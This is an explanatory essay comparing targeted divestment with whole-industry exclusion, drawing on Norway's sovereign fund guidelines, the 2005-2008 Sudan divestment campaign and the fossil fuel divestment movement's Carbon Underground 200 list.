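# Divesting from the worst offenders or from a whole industry

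## Two ways to draw the line

Divestment means selling, or refusing to buy, a company's shares or bonds because of what the company does. In the 1970s and 1980s, some institutional investors sold their holdings in companies with operations in apartheid South Africa. By 2022, about 1,500 institutions had publicly committed to some form of fossil fuel divestment, according to an estimate cited by Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), an investor network that the United Nations set up in 2006. Those institutions differed a good deal in which companies they meant to sell. An investor who objects to a harm can divest from only the companies most responsible for it or from the whole industry. The Sudan campaign of 2005 to 2008 listed the worst offenders, while many fossil fuel campaigners have wanted investors to divest from the whole industry. Investors in frontier developers, the companies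 that train the most capable general AI models, now face the same choice.

Suppose a pension fund holds shares in five companies in the thermal coal business, which supplies power stations. Company A dumps mine waste into a river that villages downstream drink from, and has ignored two orders to stop. B and C mine coal lawfully and plan to continue. D also mines coal, but has published a closing date for each of its pits and opens no new ones. E is an industrial group that earns 12 per cent of its revenue from coal and the rest from machinery.

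Under targeted divestment, the fund sells only the companies that meet stated tests of serious involvement in a harm. If the test is polluting drinking water and refusing to stop, the fund sells A and keeps the other four. Under whole-industry exclusion, the fund sells every company in a line of business, whatever its conduct. It therefore sells A, B, C and D, regardless of D's closing dates. E is harder to classify because it is a machinery maker with a coal division, and whether that puts it in the coal business is debatable. Investors usually settle such cases with a threshold, such as a share of revenue from coal, above which they exclude a company. The fund would sell E under a threshold of 10 per cent but keep it under one of 30 per cent.

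A third option, between these two, is conditional holding, in which the fund keeps or buys a company in a harmful industry only if the company has taken a stated corrective step. If the step is setting a closing date for every pit, the fund keeps D, sells A, B and C, and sells E unless it sets dates for its coal division. Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2022), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, call this "conditional investment"; elsewhere they call it tilting and describe the company worth holding as best-in-class. *Definitions for Responsible Investment Approaches* (CFA Institute, Global Sustainable Investment Alliance and PRI, 2023), a trade glossary, however, reserves "best-in-class" for screens that admit only companies above the median or average of their peers. A company with bad enough peers can pass such a screen without having changed anything.

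Under both conditional holding and targeted divestment, the fund sorts companies one by one, but the default differs. A fund that targets the worst keeps B and C because nobody has shown them to be among the worst, whereas a fund that holds conditionally sells them because they have done nothing to qualify.

Finally, the fund could keep all its shares and try engagement, which means pressing companies to change through letters, meetings and votes. PRI notes that many investors start by talking, move on to shareholder proposals, votes against directors or even lawsuits, and sell only when all of that has failed.

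### A rulebook that uses both

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the $2.3 trillion fund in which the state saves its oil revenue, has used both rules at the same time. The Norwegian government's *Guidelines for Observation and Exclusion of companies* (2022) bar the fund from holding companies that produce tobacco, recreational cannabis, or weapons such as nuclear arms and cluster munitions, however well they behave. The guidelines also allow the fund to drop a company in any industry for its conduct, if there is an unacceptable risk that it contributes to serious human rights violations, severe environmental damage, gross corruption or similar wrongs.

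The rule on coal doesn't fit neatly into either approach. A mining company or power producer becomes a candidate for exclusion if it derives 30 per cent or more of its income from thermal coal, bases 30 per cent or more of its operations on it, extracts more than 20 million tonnes a year, or has the capacity to generate more than 10,000 megawatts from it. The percentages alone would miss a very large group whose coal business is huge but only a small part of the whole, so the limits on tonnes and megawatts are there to catch it. Yet the guidelines also require Norges Bank, the central bank that manages the fund, to give weight to a company's plans for cutting back. A company like D might therefore stay in, which makes this exclusion partly a conditional holding.

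Norway separates writing these rules from applying them. The finance ministry sets both the product and the conduct grounds for exclusion, and parliament endorses them. Under the 2022 guidelines, an independent Council on Ethics investigates companies on either ground and advises the bank, which makes the decision. A 2020 review for the Norwegian government concluded that the council should continue to judge companies individually and should not be able to recommend excluding a whole sector. Excluding a whole line of business is therefore a matter for the politicians who write the rules.

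The fund currently makes no new exclusions on either ground. In 2025 it sold its shares in Caterpillar over the use of the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the occupied West Bank, and the Trump administration protested. Weeks later parliament paused all ethics-based divestment pending a review, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*; the government denied that the motive was fear of upsetting the United States. Under the interim rules in the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Ethical guidelines*, the council tells the bank which companies it is worried about, and the bank engages with them.

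In October 2026 the review commission proposed that the fund be allowed to invest again in nuclear weapons makers whose home state is an ally of Norway and holds such weapons in accordance with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran*, which cites Reuters. The ministry's proposals should follow in spring 2027. With that exception, the ban would depend on a company's home state as well as its product. If two companies made the same warhead part, the fund could invest in one but not the other because of where they are headquartered.

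### What the investor wants from selling

The right rule for the pension fund with the five coal companies depends on what the fund hopes to achieve by selling, and campaigns tend to combine several aims. *Divesting from Climate Change* (Richardson, 2017) lists among the arguments for fossil fuel divestment both a responsibility to avoid complicity in the fossil fuel economy and a responsibility to use leverage against polluters. These responsibilities can conflict, because an investor that sells its shares to avoid complicity also gives up its shareholder votes.

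The fund may want to change the company, in this case by getting A to stop poisoning the river. That aim seems to favour targeted divestment or conditional holding when the company can fix the harm, because it can then win its shareholder back. Under whole-industry exclusion, A would stay on the list even if it cleaned up, since it would still mine coal. PRI advises investors who sell to publish their reasons and the improvements that would bring them back, but this makes sense only where improvement is possible, and often it is not. PRI separates harms that are largely intrinsic to a business, such as the effect of tobacco on health, from harms that lie in particular practices, such as human rights abuses in clothing firms' supply chains. Engagement with a tobacco company has poor prospects, and a sale meant to reform it presumably does too.

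Other investors want to shrink the industry or stigmatise it. For an investor who wants less coal, A's river hardly matters, and a clean mine that produces more coal may be worse than a dirty one that produces less. This aim seems to favour excluding the whole industry. Some supporters of doing so care little about the financial effect. One of them, writing for the progressive news site Common Dreams, granted that divestment does not hurt fossil fuel companies financially, but argued that it makes the industry disreputable, which weakens it politically and makes it easier for governments to act on climate change. Excluding only the worst companies could even work against that purpose, since an investor who publicly condemns A alone leaves B and C looking respectable.

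The remaining aim is to take no part in the wrong, and an investor can hold it without expecting to affect anyone. A Norwegian committee set out this aim carefully in 2003, when it drew up the ethical basis of the country's oil fund. In the government's *The Petroleum Fund*, the committee distinguished obligations to influence the world for the better, to avoid complicity, and to punish. It thought the fund should not punish companies. If the fund sold, it should do so to avoid complicity in future wrongs, so past wrongs would not be a reason to sell a company that had truly stopped. The committee also held that one can be complicit without making any difference. Someone who holds the door for a bank robber is an accomplice, even if the robber could easily have opened it himself. The robber's children are not accomplices, although the stolen money pays for their upbringing.

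Not everyone would accept the children's case as an analogy for the shareholder's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* gives three readings of the idea that an investment can be morally tainted. The first is that profiting from another's wrongdoing is wrong in itself, which goes further than the Norwegian committee was willing to go. The second is that the wrong lies in harming people or helping others to harm them. The third is that the wrong is symbolic, because the investor appears to accept or support what the company does.

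Which rule this aim favours depends on what the wrong is. If it is dumping waste, selling A is enough, but if it is mining coal, an investor who holds even D takes part in it. An investor who is unsure will probably lean towards excluding the whole industry, because that covers both possibilities.

### How a sale can reach a company

Investors whose aim is to take no part can achieve it just by selling. The other aims require the sale to affect the company, and how it could do that is less obvious than it sounds.

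When a company issues new shares or bonds, it sells them in the primary market and receives the money. Investors then trade them in the secondary market, and the company receives nothing. If the pension fund sells its stake in A, another investor pays the fund, and A's cash doesn't change. Edmans and colleagues therefore reject the popular comparison with a consumer boycott. A boycott reduces a company's revenue unless other customers step in, whereas an investor cannot sell at all unless another investor buys. This is the problem of replacement, where another investor or company takes the place of the one that leaves. It can also arise among the companies, since B may dig more if A shuts a mine.

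A sale can still work indirectly, through the share price. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) explain that the price has to fall to attract buyers for the shares the fund is selling. A lower price for the same expected profits gives those buyers a higher return. This raises the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors to raise money, so fewer new projects are worth undertaking.

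For example, suppose investors expect A to earn $10 a share every year and will pay $100 a share, a return of 10 per cent. If they will buy the departing fund's shares only at $95, the return they require rises to about 10.5 per cent. A new coal pit would cost A $100 million and should bring in $10.2 million a year indefinitely. That income is worth $102 million today at 10 per cent but only about $97 million at 10.5 per cent, so A should dig the pit at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

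The effect of divestment depends on how far the share price falls, which depends on how readily other investors buy the shares. Funds that track a stock market index buy whatever is in the index. Hedge funds may also want shares that have become cheap for ethical reasons, as PRI points out.

The share price can also matter to managers, even when the company does not need new money. A low price may lead to a takeover, the chief executive's dismissal or a damaged reputation. If investors buy shares only when managers take a corrective step, managers gain a higher share price by taking it. Edmans and colleagues treat this incentive as a separate channel from the cost of raising capital. It exists only if investors' decisions depend on what the company does, and under whole-industry exclusion they do not.

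Shares also carry votes, so selling them may well weaken shareholder pressure on A. The fund sold because it cared about the river, and whoever bought the shares probably cares less, as Berk and van Binsbergen observe, though in principle the new owners could press A harder than the old ones did.

Divestment can also work through a company's reputation. This depends more on the announcement than on the trade, so a fund that sells quietly cannot use it. The Norwegian committee of 2003 thought that a fund could send a signal to executives, customers and other investors by openly explaining why it would not buy a share, especially if the explanation told them something new. It did not expect much effect on the share price. PRI describes the larger hope, that disgrace will spread from a company to its industry and lead to legislation, as speculative and difficult to measure.

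An investor can also refuse to buy new bonds in the primary market, where the company does receive the money. PRI thinks this may influence a company more than selling its shares would, and describes investors who turn down the debt but keep their shares so they can vote. Berk and van Binsbergen doubt it. They argue that plenty of other lenders and shareholders will fund a profitable project, so investors who refuse new bonds can be replaced, just as those who sell shares can.

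People who would divest from only the worst companies and people who would divest from the whole industry disagree about three things. The first is which rule is more likely to get A to clean its river or the five companies to dig less coal, one that lets a company win investors back through good conduct or one that requires it to leave the business. The second is how to read the record of past campaigns, including what the companies on the lists did and who bought the shares. The third is whether the wrong lies in A's conduct or in the coal business itself, and they would still disagree about that even if the evidence settled the other two.

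## The case for singling out the worst offenders: the Sudan campaign

In 2003 rebels in Darfur, in western Sudan, took up arms against the government in Khartoum. The army and an allied militia, the Janjaweed, responded by attacking civilians. About two million people fled their homes, and estimates of the number killed run into the hundreds of thousands. The US Congress declared the killings genocide in July 2004, and Secretary of State Colin Powell did so that September. Sanctions dating from 1997 already kept most American companies out of Sudan, and Russia and China, which sold arms to Khartoum, protected it in the UN Security Council. But American pension funds and universities owned shares in Asian and European companies that did business there, and they could sell those shares.

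### From four companies to nearly all

Eric Reeves, a Smith College professor and independent researcher on Sudan, was an early advocate of divestment. *Arguments for the Efficacy of Targeted Divestment from Sudan* (2006), by the Sudan Divestment Task Force, quotes his argument that the Sudanese government owed so much abroad that foreign investment was a "financial lifeline" for it.

Universities responded with short lists. Harvard sold $4.4 million of shares in PetroChina, a Chinese oil company, in April 2005. Two months later Stanford divested from four companies: PetroChina, its Chinese rival Sinopec, the Russian oil company Tatneft and the Swiss engineering group ABB. The Stanford students who had done the research meant the four as examples of the kinds of companies to sell. Northwestern, the University of Southern California and the state of Oregon still chose the same four, and the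 Task Force could not establish why Oregon had picked them when it surveyed the movement in 2007. Yale barred seven companies and Amherst barred 21. The University of Illinois divested from Deutsche Post, Hyundai, Siemens and Total in 2007, although the Task Force had never listed Deutsche Post or Hyundai and Siemens had already agreed to leave Sudan.

Some states went much further. Oregon's 2005 law covered any company with equipment, staff or property in Sudan. Illinois also included companies whose only link to Sudan was supplying, buying from or distributing for another company on the list. Both states made exceptions for humanitarian work, journalism and American companies with federal permission to operate there. Otherwise a link to Sudan was enough, whatever the company did there, so these laws resembled whole-industry exclusion but applied to a country instead of a line of business.

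Such a rule can exclude the wrong companies. In 2007 Claymore Securities launched an index fund that screened out large American companies with operations linked to Sudan. The Task Force pointed out that the index behind the fund contained no company it wanted anyone to sell, so the screen could remove only companies that the campaigners wanted left alone. Because of the sanctions, the American companies still working in Sudan were there under licence, supplying such things as aid, medical equipment and farm goods.

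The Task Force grew out of a campaign at the University of California, where Jason Miller in San Francisco and Adam Sterling in Los Angeles had helped argue for divestment. In March 2006 the university agreed to sell its holdings in nine companies and write to four others. That year the Genocide Intervention Network, an advocacy group, launched the Task Force as a national body, with Sterling as director. Sterling explained in *Sudan Divestment Campaign's Goals and Tactics and the Corporate Responsibility*, published by African Arguments, that the Task Force was meant to replace the sweeping state laws and the universities' improvised lists with common standards. A company that wanted to satisfy its critics would then know what they were asking for.

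### The tests

The Task Force advised investors to divest from a company only if it provided revenue or arms to the government, brought minimal benefit to the country's underprivileged, and had no significant policy on Darfur. They could therefore keep their holdings in a company that paid the government but also served poor regions, or in one that had taken a serious position on the killing.

The Task Force exempted companies that supplied only goods or services for relieving suffering or for health, welfare, education or religious life. It also exempted agriculture, which employed 80 per cent of Sudan's workforce, and most producers of ordinary consumer goods. A Canadian partner of the campaign told Canada's parliament, according to openparliament.ca, that it did not want an embargo or boycott and that companies outside the worst group should be encouraged to invest.

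Oil was the main target because the Task Force believed Khartoum was spending the proceeds on its military. It relied on a 2003 Human Rights Watch report, which compared Sudan's 2001 military budget of about $349 million with that year's oil revenue of about $580 million. Cash military spending had risen by 45 per cent in the two years after the oil began to flow. These figures come from the earlier war between the government and the south, and the Task Force inferred that the government was using oil money the same way in Darfur.

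Electricity, telephones and construction were harder to judge, since a poor country needs all of them. The Task Force thought most projects in these industries served Khartoum and the people around it. Reeves compared Sudan to the United States east of the Mississippi, and said the benefits went to an area the size of Delaware. Even so, the Task Force required stronger evidence of complicity for a power company than for an oil company, and was very reluctant to act against telephone companies.

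### From a letter to a sale

The Task Force's staff searched news reports, company websites and companies' letters to investors, questioned the companies and consulted foreign policy experts. They then ranked the companies, starting with the worst. The list in *Companies Warranting Scrutiny* (2006), updated that July, began with India's Oil and Natural Gas Company (ONGC) and ended with Cummins, an American engine maker. Later editions had separate categories for the "highest offenders" and for companies that investors should only engage with.

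An investor that found one of the worst offenders in its portfolio was supposed to write to the company before selling its shares. The pension fund for Los Angeles city employees set aside six months for engagement, while Kansas gave companies 90 days to reply. *Sudan Divestment Report* (Conroy, 2017), the final report to legislators from Alan Conroy, head of the Kansas public employees' fund, describes the rest of the Kansas procedure. A company had to explain what substantial action it had taken over Darfur, or show sufficient progress towards it. If it did neither, the fund could buy no more of its shares and had 18 months to sell those it owned. The trustees could keep the shares if they judged that selling would conflict with their duty to pensioners. When a company no longer met the criteria for divestment, the fund took it off the list and told its investment managers that they could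 buy the shares again.

Sterling described divestment as a tactic for companies that did not respond to engagement. Companies were supposed to change mainly because of the threat of divestment, and every sale meant that the threat had failed with that company.

### Three companies under the tests

ONGC, which the Indian government controls, easily met the first test because it was one of the largest foreign companies in Sudanese oil. On the second, the Task Force relied largely on its general argument that oil money reached the army but seldom the poor. The company's own statements settled the third. When CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, barred future investment in ONGC in 2006, the company's finance director said that ONGC did not care whether CalPERS invested, had more than 300 other foreign institutional investors, and would carry on in Sudan.

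His reply made ONGC an obvious choice for divestment, but it also exposed a problem with the method. A company that isn't worried about losing a shareholder will probably ignore the letter too, so the tests tend to select the companies that divestment is least likely to influence.

Bharat Heavy Electricals, another Indian state company, had won a contract from Sudan's government to build a power station at Kosti. Because of the contract, India extended Sudan a $350 million line of credit without human rights conditions. The Task Force concluded from the plant's location that the electricity would go mainly to Khartoum and its surroundings rather than to the neglected east, south and west. This was the weakest part of the case, because the Task Force did not cite a plan for distributing the power. On the third test, it found that the company had said nothing about Darfur and had spoken of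 Sudan only as a promising place for business.

The Task Force also held Bharat's nationality against it. It accused India, among other countries, of obstructing international action, and thought Indian companies deserved special scrutiny because their contracts strengthened ties between the Indian and Sudanese governments. None of the three tests covers diplomacy, so two companies doing identical work could have ended up in different places on the list because of their home governments.

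PetroChina raised a different problem because it did not operate in Sudan, although its parent, China National Petroleum Corporation (CNPC), did. In 1999 CNPC announced plans to sell $10 billion of shares in New York. After human rights groups objected, it created PetroChina to operate only inside China, and sold $2.9 billion of that company's shares in 2000. CalPERS and TIAA-CREF, a large pension provider, refused to buy. They were refusing shares in the primary market, and the offering did shrink, but CNPC stayed in Sudan. Harvard's shareholder committee later found that CNPC owned 90 per cent of PetroChina and that CNPC executives filled most of its senior posts. The Task Force considered the separation largely nominal and ranked PetroChina second.

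### Were the tests too easy to pass?

The Task Force was lenient with some companies that had substantial business in Sudan. Alstom and ABB both worked on the Merowe Dam, which was displacing 50,000 people from the Nile valley. ABB also supplied equipment to Sudan's largest oil consortium. Yet the Task Force ranked ABB below Alstom, chiefly because ABB answered its critics and Alstom hardly did. The Task Force also reported a debate over whether investors should sell ABB or keep talking to it. Siemens refused a request from CalPERS to stop its operations and told the fund that it did not generally pressure the governments of countries where it worked. The Task Force still suggested public letters rather than divestment.

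La Mancha Resources, a Canadian company with a gold mine in eastern Sudan, was the campaigners' best answer to the objection that a company could keep paying Khartoum and escape the list by saying the right things. After months of talks with the Task Force, according to Sterling, La Mancha agreed to raise Darfur with senior Sudanese officials and to make no further investments until the government let a joint UN and African Union peacekeeping force deploy fully. It also promised a large contribution to a humanitarian project in Darfur, which an independent party would have to approve and verify, and submitted its labour, environmental and security practices to outside evaluation. If La Mancha had left instead, the mine would have gone to the Sudanese government under its contract.

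That is a strong reply for this mine, but it doesn't cover every company. ABB's contracts, for instance, would not necessarily have passed to the state if ABB had left. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the Task Force's original argument, made in March 2006, that Khartoum ignored diplomacy and gave way only when it stood to lose money. Sterling later wrote that the Task Force very rarely asked a company to withdraw. A company that stays can withhold new investment, as La Mancha did, but the revenue from its existing business continues. Its conversations with ministers are also a form of the diplomacy that the Task Force had said did not work.

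The more forgiving treatment of other companies is easier to defend. Total held rights to an oil block but was not drilling, and was willing to discuss Sudan with CalPERS. White Nile Petroleum had its contract with the government of southern Sudan, which owned almost half of the company, so its profits might go to the people the second test was meant to protect. Cummins found that engines from its Chinese joint venture had ended up in military trucks sold to Sudan. It banned all sales there and told its partners it wanted no more of the venture's parts to reach the country. The Task Force praised the company and kept it at the bottom of the ranking while checking whether the partners complied.

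### How the model became law

By January 2008, 22 states had adopted Sudan divestment policies, 15 of them on the Task Force's model, according to JURIST's *US increases pressure on Sudan via Accountability and Divestment Act* (2008). Sterling later put the number at 29.

Kansas's 2007 law, as Conroy summarised it, applied to companies with active business operations in Sudan. The fund could not invest in an oil company unless the company took substantial action over Darfur. The same rule applied to power companies that lacked significant operations in the east, south and west of the country. Companies in other industries that lacked such operations were excluded only if they had been complicit in the genocide. A separate provision barred the fund from investing in suppliers of military equipment.

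Legislators had thus based the second test on where a company operated. This made the test easier to apply, because a pension fund can find that out more easily than whom the company benefits. Legislators also dropped the test for oil companies, which got no credit for working in a neglected region. An oil company could get off the list only by leaving Sudan or acting over Darfur, so for oil the targeted law was quite close to a blanket one.

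Florida's law, *Fla. Stat. 215.473*, considered a company complicit if it had directly supported or promoted the genocidal campaign in the preceding 20 months. Its examples include preventing the victims in Darfur from communicating with each other and encouraging Sudanese citizens to speak out against an internationally approved security force. The first example closely resembles an allegation in the Task Force's 2006 profile of Sudatel, the partly state-owned telephone company. Brian Steidle, a former US marine who had worked with the African Union's peacekeepers in Darfur, told the Task Force that he had repeatedly seen the mobile network go down before raids on villages, so that villagers could not warn one another. Florida also counted parents, majority-owned subsidiaries and affiliates as part of a company, which covered structures like PetroChina's.

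It remained unclear whether states could pass such laws. The National Foreign Trade Council, which represented more than 300 multinational companies, opposed them. Boustany (2006) reported in *Sudan divestment effort gains momentum* that the council had persuaded Congress to drop a clause in a Sudan sanctions bill that endorsed state divestment. The council also sued over the Illinois law, and in early 2007 a federal district court held the law unconstitutional in *National Foreign Trade Council v. Giannoulias* (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

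The defeat of the broadest law could encourage advocates of targeting, but the ruling did not establish that a narrower one was safe. If the objection is that a state is making its own foreign policy, it also applies to a state that sells its shares in ten companies over Darfur, so the states needed permission from Congress.

The Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act, *Public Law 110–174* (2007), became law on 31 December 2007. It authorised state and local governments to divest from companies in four lines of business: oil, power, mining and military equipment, which it defined to include radar systems and military-grade transport vehicles. Both had caused difficulty for the Task Force, which had been unsure how to treat an Italian company that sold civilian radar to Sudan. According to a congressional summary, *Fact Sheet Sudan Accountability and Divestment Act* (2007), the act ruled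 out the argument that federal law overrides the divestment measures it authorises. It also protected fund managers from legal action if they sold on the basis of credible public information, and required companies seeking federal contracts to certify that they did no business in the four sectors. The legal protections covered only those sectors, so Congress had in effect endorsed targeted laws and left laws as broad as the first Illinois one without the same protection.

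Illinois moved closer to the Task Force's procedure with a 2015 law, which Akin Gump's *SB 1761 Illinois requires state retirement systems to divest* (2015) describes. A state board lists Sudan-restricted companies and writes to each company it adds. The pension funds must sell their holdings in a company only if it continues the conduct that put it on the list.

### Keeping the lists and closing them

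A targeted list takes continuous work. Kansas bought a monthly list from Institutional Shareholder Services, a research firm, and compared it with a second one from the EIRIS Conflict Risk Network. Much of the work was tracking subsidiaries, which the two firms kept adding and removing. Companies also returned to the lists. Siemens, which had agreed to leave Sudan by 2007, reappeared on the network's list in May 2017. Kansas wrote to Siemens, found its answer insufficient and told its fund managers to sell.

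They may never have done so. The Kansas law was due to lapse when the United States revoked its sanctions on Sudan, which it did on 12 October 2017. The fund told its managers that they could stop any sales in progress. At the end of September it had still held $21.3 million of Siemens and $19.6 million of Atlas Copco, a Swedish machinery maker that was also awaiting sale. A further $14.7 million was in an international index fund, which the law exempted because leaving it would have cost too much. In total the fund had $55.7 million in companies on the Sudan list, or 0.29 per cent of its portfolio. Conroy called the exposure "low and fairly consistent", though over ten years of divestment it had risen from $15.2 million, or 0.11 per cent, in June 2007.

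The Task Force designed its model so that divestment would stop once Sudan met certain conditions for peace and stability. Kansas tied the end to American sanctions instead. That gave its lawyers a clear date, but it meant that a foreign policy decision in Washington released every company on the list at once, including Siemens, whose answer the fund had just rejected.

San Francisco's pension fund, which had restricted Sudan investments since 2006, kept its restrictions but changed its tests. In February 2020, after a coup had removed President Omar al-Bashir, it stopped treating oil, mining and power as grounds for exclusion if a company had adequate controls on environmental, social and governance risks. Braitberg, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Divestment in Sudan*, then reviewed 39 companies individually. They found none with military business or complicity in the genocide,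 and recommended restricting three: Petronas, the Chinese equipment maker Harbin Electric and a company called Offtec. They left CNPC off the list despite its direct ties to Sudanese oil, and noted that it had upgraded its compliance manual and training. In 2006 the Task Force had asked companies what they were doing about mass killing, but with that emergency apparently over, CNPC could pass on the basis of its compliance procedures.

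San Francisco's staff were prepared to recommend ending the restrictions if the United States took Sudan off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, a civilian took over leadership of the transitional government on schedule, and the military stepped aside at elections in 2022. The army seized full power in October 2021, before those elections could take place. Maryland never closed its list, and its State Retirement Agency was still publishing *Divestiture Reports* in October 2025.

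### Why the campaigners preferred a short list

The Task Force wanted to put as much pressure as possible on the government while doing "minimal harm to innocent Sudanese". It argued that these aims were compatible because ordinary people received so little of the money. In 2000 the government had set aside about $3 million for development in the south, around 1 per cent of its military spending. In 2005 foreign donors pledged $1.9 billion for Sudan over three years. Each year's share was 44 per cent larger than the government's entire social spending in 2004, and divestment would not affect this aid. When Amherst voted to sell, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, a trustee of the college, similarly said he saw little or no benefit to Sudanese people from the investments on its list.

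This is the most persuasive part of the case for targeting, since it gives a reason to spare a farm supplier or a clinic that a blanket law would hit. The Task Force weakened it somewhat with a comparison to Nazi Germany, asking whether anyone would have worried that divesting from IBM, whose machines helped the Nazis identify their victims, would affect German economic growth. But if stopping a genocide outweighs long-term economic damage, that is a reason to sell every company whose departure would hurt the regime, including farm suppliers. Targeting makes sense only if harm to bystanders still counts, or if the exempt companies matter little to the government.

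A short list is also cheaper for pension funds. To comply with the first Illinois law, the state's funds turned to managers such as Northern Trust, which built Sudan-free versions of seven market indexes. By contrast, funds that followed the targeted model often had little to sell. Pittsburgh's municipal pension fund sold $385,000 of Schlumberger, an oil services company, and the University of Massachusetts sold 0.18 per cent of its endowment. Trustees could agree to such small sales without worrying much about returns.

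Sales of this size, though, could hardly have moved a share price. Many investors also kept the shares they held through pooled funds, where an outside manager chooses the shares for several clients. Harvard sold about $12.7 million of directly held shares in PetroChina and Sinopec, but in July 2007 it still indirectly held at least $26 million in the highest offenders. If the campaign had an effect, it probably came through reputation and the prospect of more sales.

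Finally, the campaigners argued that targeting gave companies a reason to change, because a company could get off the list by protesting to Khartoum and funding aid in Darfur. Many managers would presumably find this easier than abandoning a mine or a contract to satisfy a blanket law, so more of them might agree to it.

The evidence available in 2006 did not really test this. The Task Force cited Xerox, which was ending its relationship with its Khartoum distributor partly because of the prospect of divestment, and 3M, which had stopped all sales except to the UN for relief work. Both had cut back their business, as a blanket law would demand, and neither was on the July 2006 list. The Task Force also pointed to Sudan's greater cooperation against terrorism after 1997 as evidence that Khartoum gave way to economic pressure. But the American sanctions of that year were broad, and the attacks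 of September 2001 gave Khartoum another reason to cooperate.

The Task Force's other example was closer to what it proposed. A campaign begun in the late 1990s against the Canadian oil company Talisman had led it to leave Sudan. The Task Force wrote that two more oil companies, Lundin and OMV, followed within six months, shortly before the government entered peace talks with the south. But in its July 2006 list, the Task Force itself described Lundin as one of the few Western oil companies that had remained in Sudan, and as preparing to drill.

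By January 2008 the Task Force could name nine companies, including ABB, Siemens, Schlumberger and La Mancha, that had left Sudan, promised to leave or significantly changed their behaviour since the campaign spread. The nine did not include the state-controlled Asian oil companies at the top of its 2006 list.

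## The case for excluding a whole industry, and coal first as a middle course

Students at Swarthmore College, near Philadelphia, started the fossil fuel divestment movement with a short list of companies. One student wrote in Common Dreams (2013) that some of them had travelled to West Virginia to see mountaintop removal, in which mining companies blast the top off a mountain to reach the coal. They formed a group called Swarthmore Mountain Justice between 2010 and 2012 (accounts differ on the date) and asked the college to sell its holdings in 16 fossil fuel companies, which they called the "sordid sixteen". Like the Sudan campaigners, they targeted only the companies they thought were worst.

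The movement soon dropped this approach. In 2012 the writer Bill McKibben and his climate campaign group, 350.org, began urging universities to sell their investments in the whole industry. Early in 2013 students from more than 70 colleges and environmental organisations met at Swarthmore to agree on a common message, according to The Nation's *Divestment Convergence at Swarthmore Kicks Off*.

### Why sixteen companies were too few

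A coal company can stop blasting mountains and stay in business, but it can't keep selling coal without contributing to climate change. Most of the carbon dioxide comes from burning the coal, and a tonne from a carefully run mine gives off as much when burned as a similar tonne from a reckless one.

This complaint also applies to oil and gas, because the world's reserves are so large. *Report of the President's Advisory Committee on Divestment from Fossil Fuels* (Karney, Burns and colleagues, 2015), written for the University of Toronto, opposed excluding the whole industry but set out the arithmetic behind the demand. According to the report, a reasonable chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C requires that total emissions not exceed 1,000 gigatonnes by 2050. Burning all proved reserves would exceed that limit, by 300 per cent in some estimates. For the looser target of 2°C, research cited in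 the report found that a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and over 80 per cent of coal reserves would have to stay in the ground. Excluding only the worst offenders is a poor answer to that problem, since every company can claim that its own reserves are among those the world may still burn.

McKibben also had a political aim. In WHYY's *Students waiting for change where the divestment movement was born*, he said nobody expected a college to bankrupt Exxon by selling its shares. He hoped to begin "politically bankrupting" the industry, until politicians would be as embarrassed to take its money as to take tobacco money. Blaming 16 companies would have done little to achieve that.

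The carbon budget shows that the companies cannot safely sell all their reserves, but not that they should sell none, as the campaigners wanted to prove. Campaigners could reply that no company was offering to leave its own share in the ground, but the gap in their argument gave their opponents in Toronto a chance to object.

### A list ranked by size

Campaigners demanding that a university sell its holdings in a whole industry had to say which companies were in it. The divestment campaign adopted a list of companies with large fossil fuel reserves that the Carbon Tracker Initiative, a London think tank, had published in 2011. Most campaigns later used a version called the Carbon Underground 200, which contains 100 coal companies and 100 oil and gas companies.

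FFI Solutions (2020), the research firm behind the list, describes how it works. The firm starts with the reserves that listed companies report. For coal it counts proven and probable reserves, meaning coal that is economical to mine, and credits each company according to its share of each mine. For oil and gas it counts only proven reserves, which have a 90 per cent chance of extraction in the near term. It then sorts the reserves by type, because anthracite, lignite, oil sands and natural gas hold different amounts of energy and carbon, and applies the formula

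E = R × V × C × F

where E is potential emissions, R is reserves, V is the energy in each unit of fuel, C is the carbon in each unit of energy, and F converts carbon into carbon dioxide.

If a company owns 100 million tonnes of bituminous coal, the most common type, burning it all would release about 238 million tonnes (0.24 gigatonnes) of carbon dioxide. This estimate assumes 25 gigajoules of energy per tonne of coal and 26 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule, which are round figures close to the defaults of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The reserves would then hold 2.5 billion gigajoules of energy and 65 million tonnes of carbon, and every 12 tonnes of carbon burned produces 44 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The same tonnage of lignite, a softer and wetter coal, would release roughly half as much.

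Every quarter, FFI Solutions adds up the results for each company, ranks the coal companies and the oil and gas companies separately, and keeps the top 100 of each. The two rankings cover 97 or 98 per cent of the reserves that listed companies own in each category, so selling all 200 companies removes nearly all listed fossil fuel reserves from an investor's portfolio.

Fossil Free, a campaign website, stated that campaigns around the world were using the list "as the definition for 'fossil fuel companies'". That definition excludes the coal miner ranked 101st, however it behaves, as well as power companies that burn coal but own none and firms that build pipelines. FFI Solutions itself tracks more than 625 reserve owners. A company can also move down the ranking by selling a coalfield to a private buyer or by mining its coal without adding new reserves, and neither keeps any carbon in the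 ground.

Campaigners therefore used "the whole industry" to mean the companies that owned the most reserves. The list still differed from the Sudan lists because nothing a company said to its critics could get it removed.

### The case for starting with coal

Many universities and pension funds would not sell their shares in 200 companies, some of them among the largest on the stock market. Some of these investors excluded only coal. As the campaigners wanted, they ruled out every company in an industry regardless of its conduct, but coal is a much smaller industry than fossil fuels as a whole.

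The physical argument for excluding coal first starts with its carbon content. According to the IPCC's figures, coal contains about 26 kilograms of carbon per gigajoule, against 20 for crude oil and 15 for natural gas, so for the same energy it releases about 30 per cent more carbon than oil and about 70 per cent more than gas. Coal also has by far the largest share of reserves that must stay unburned.

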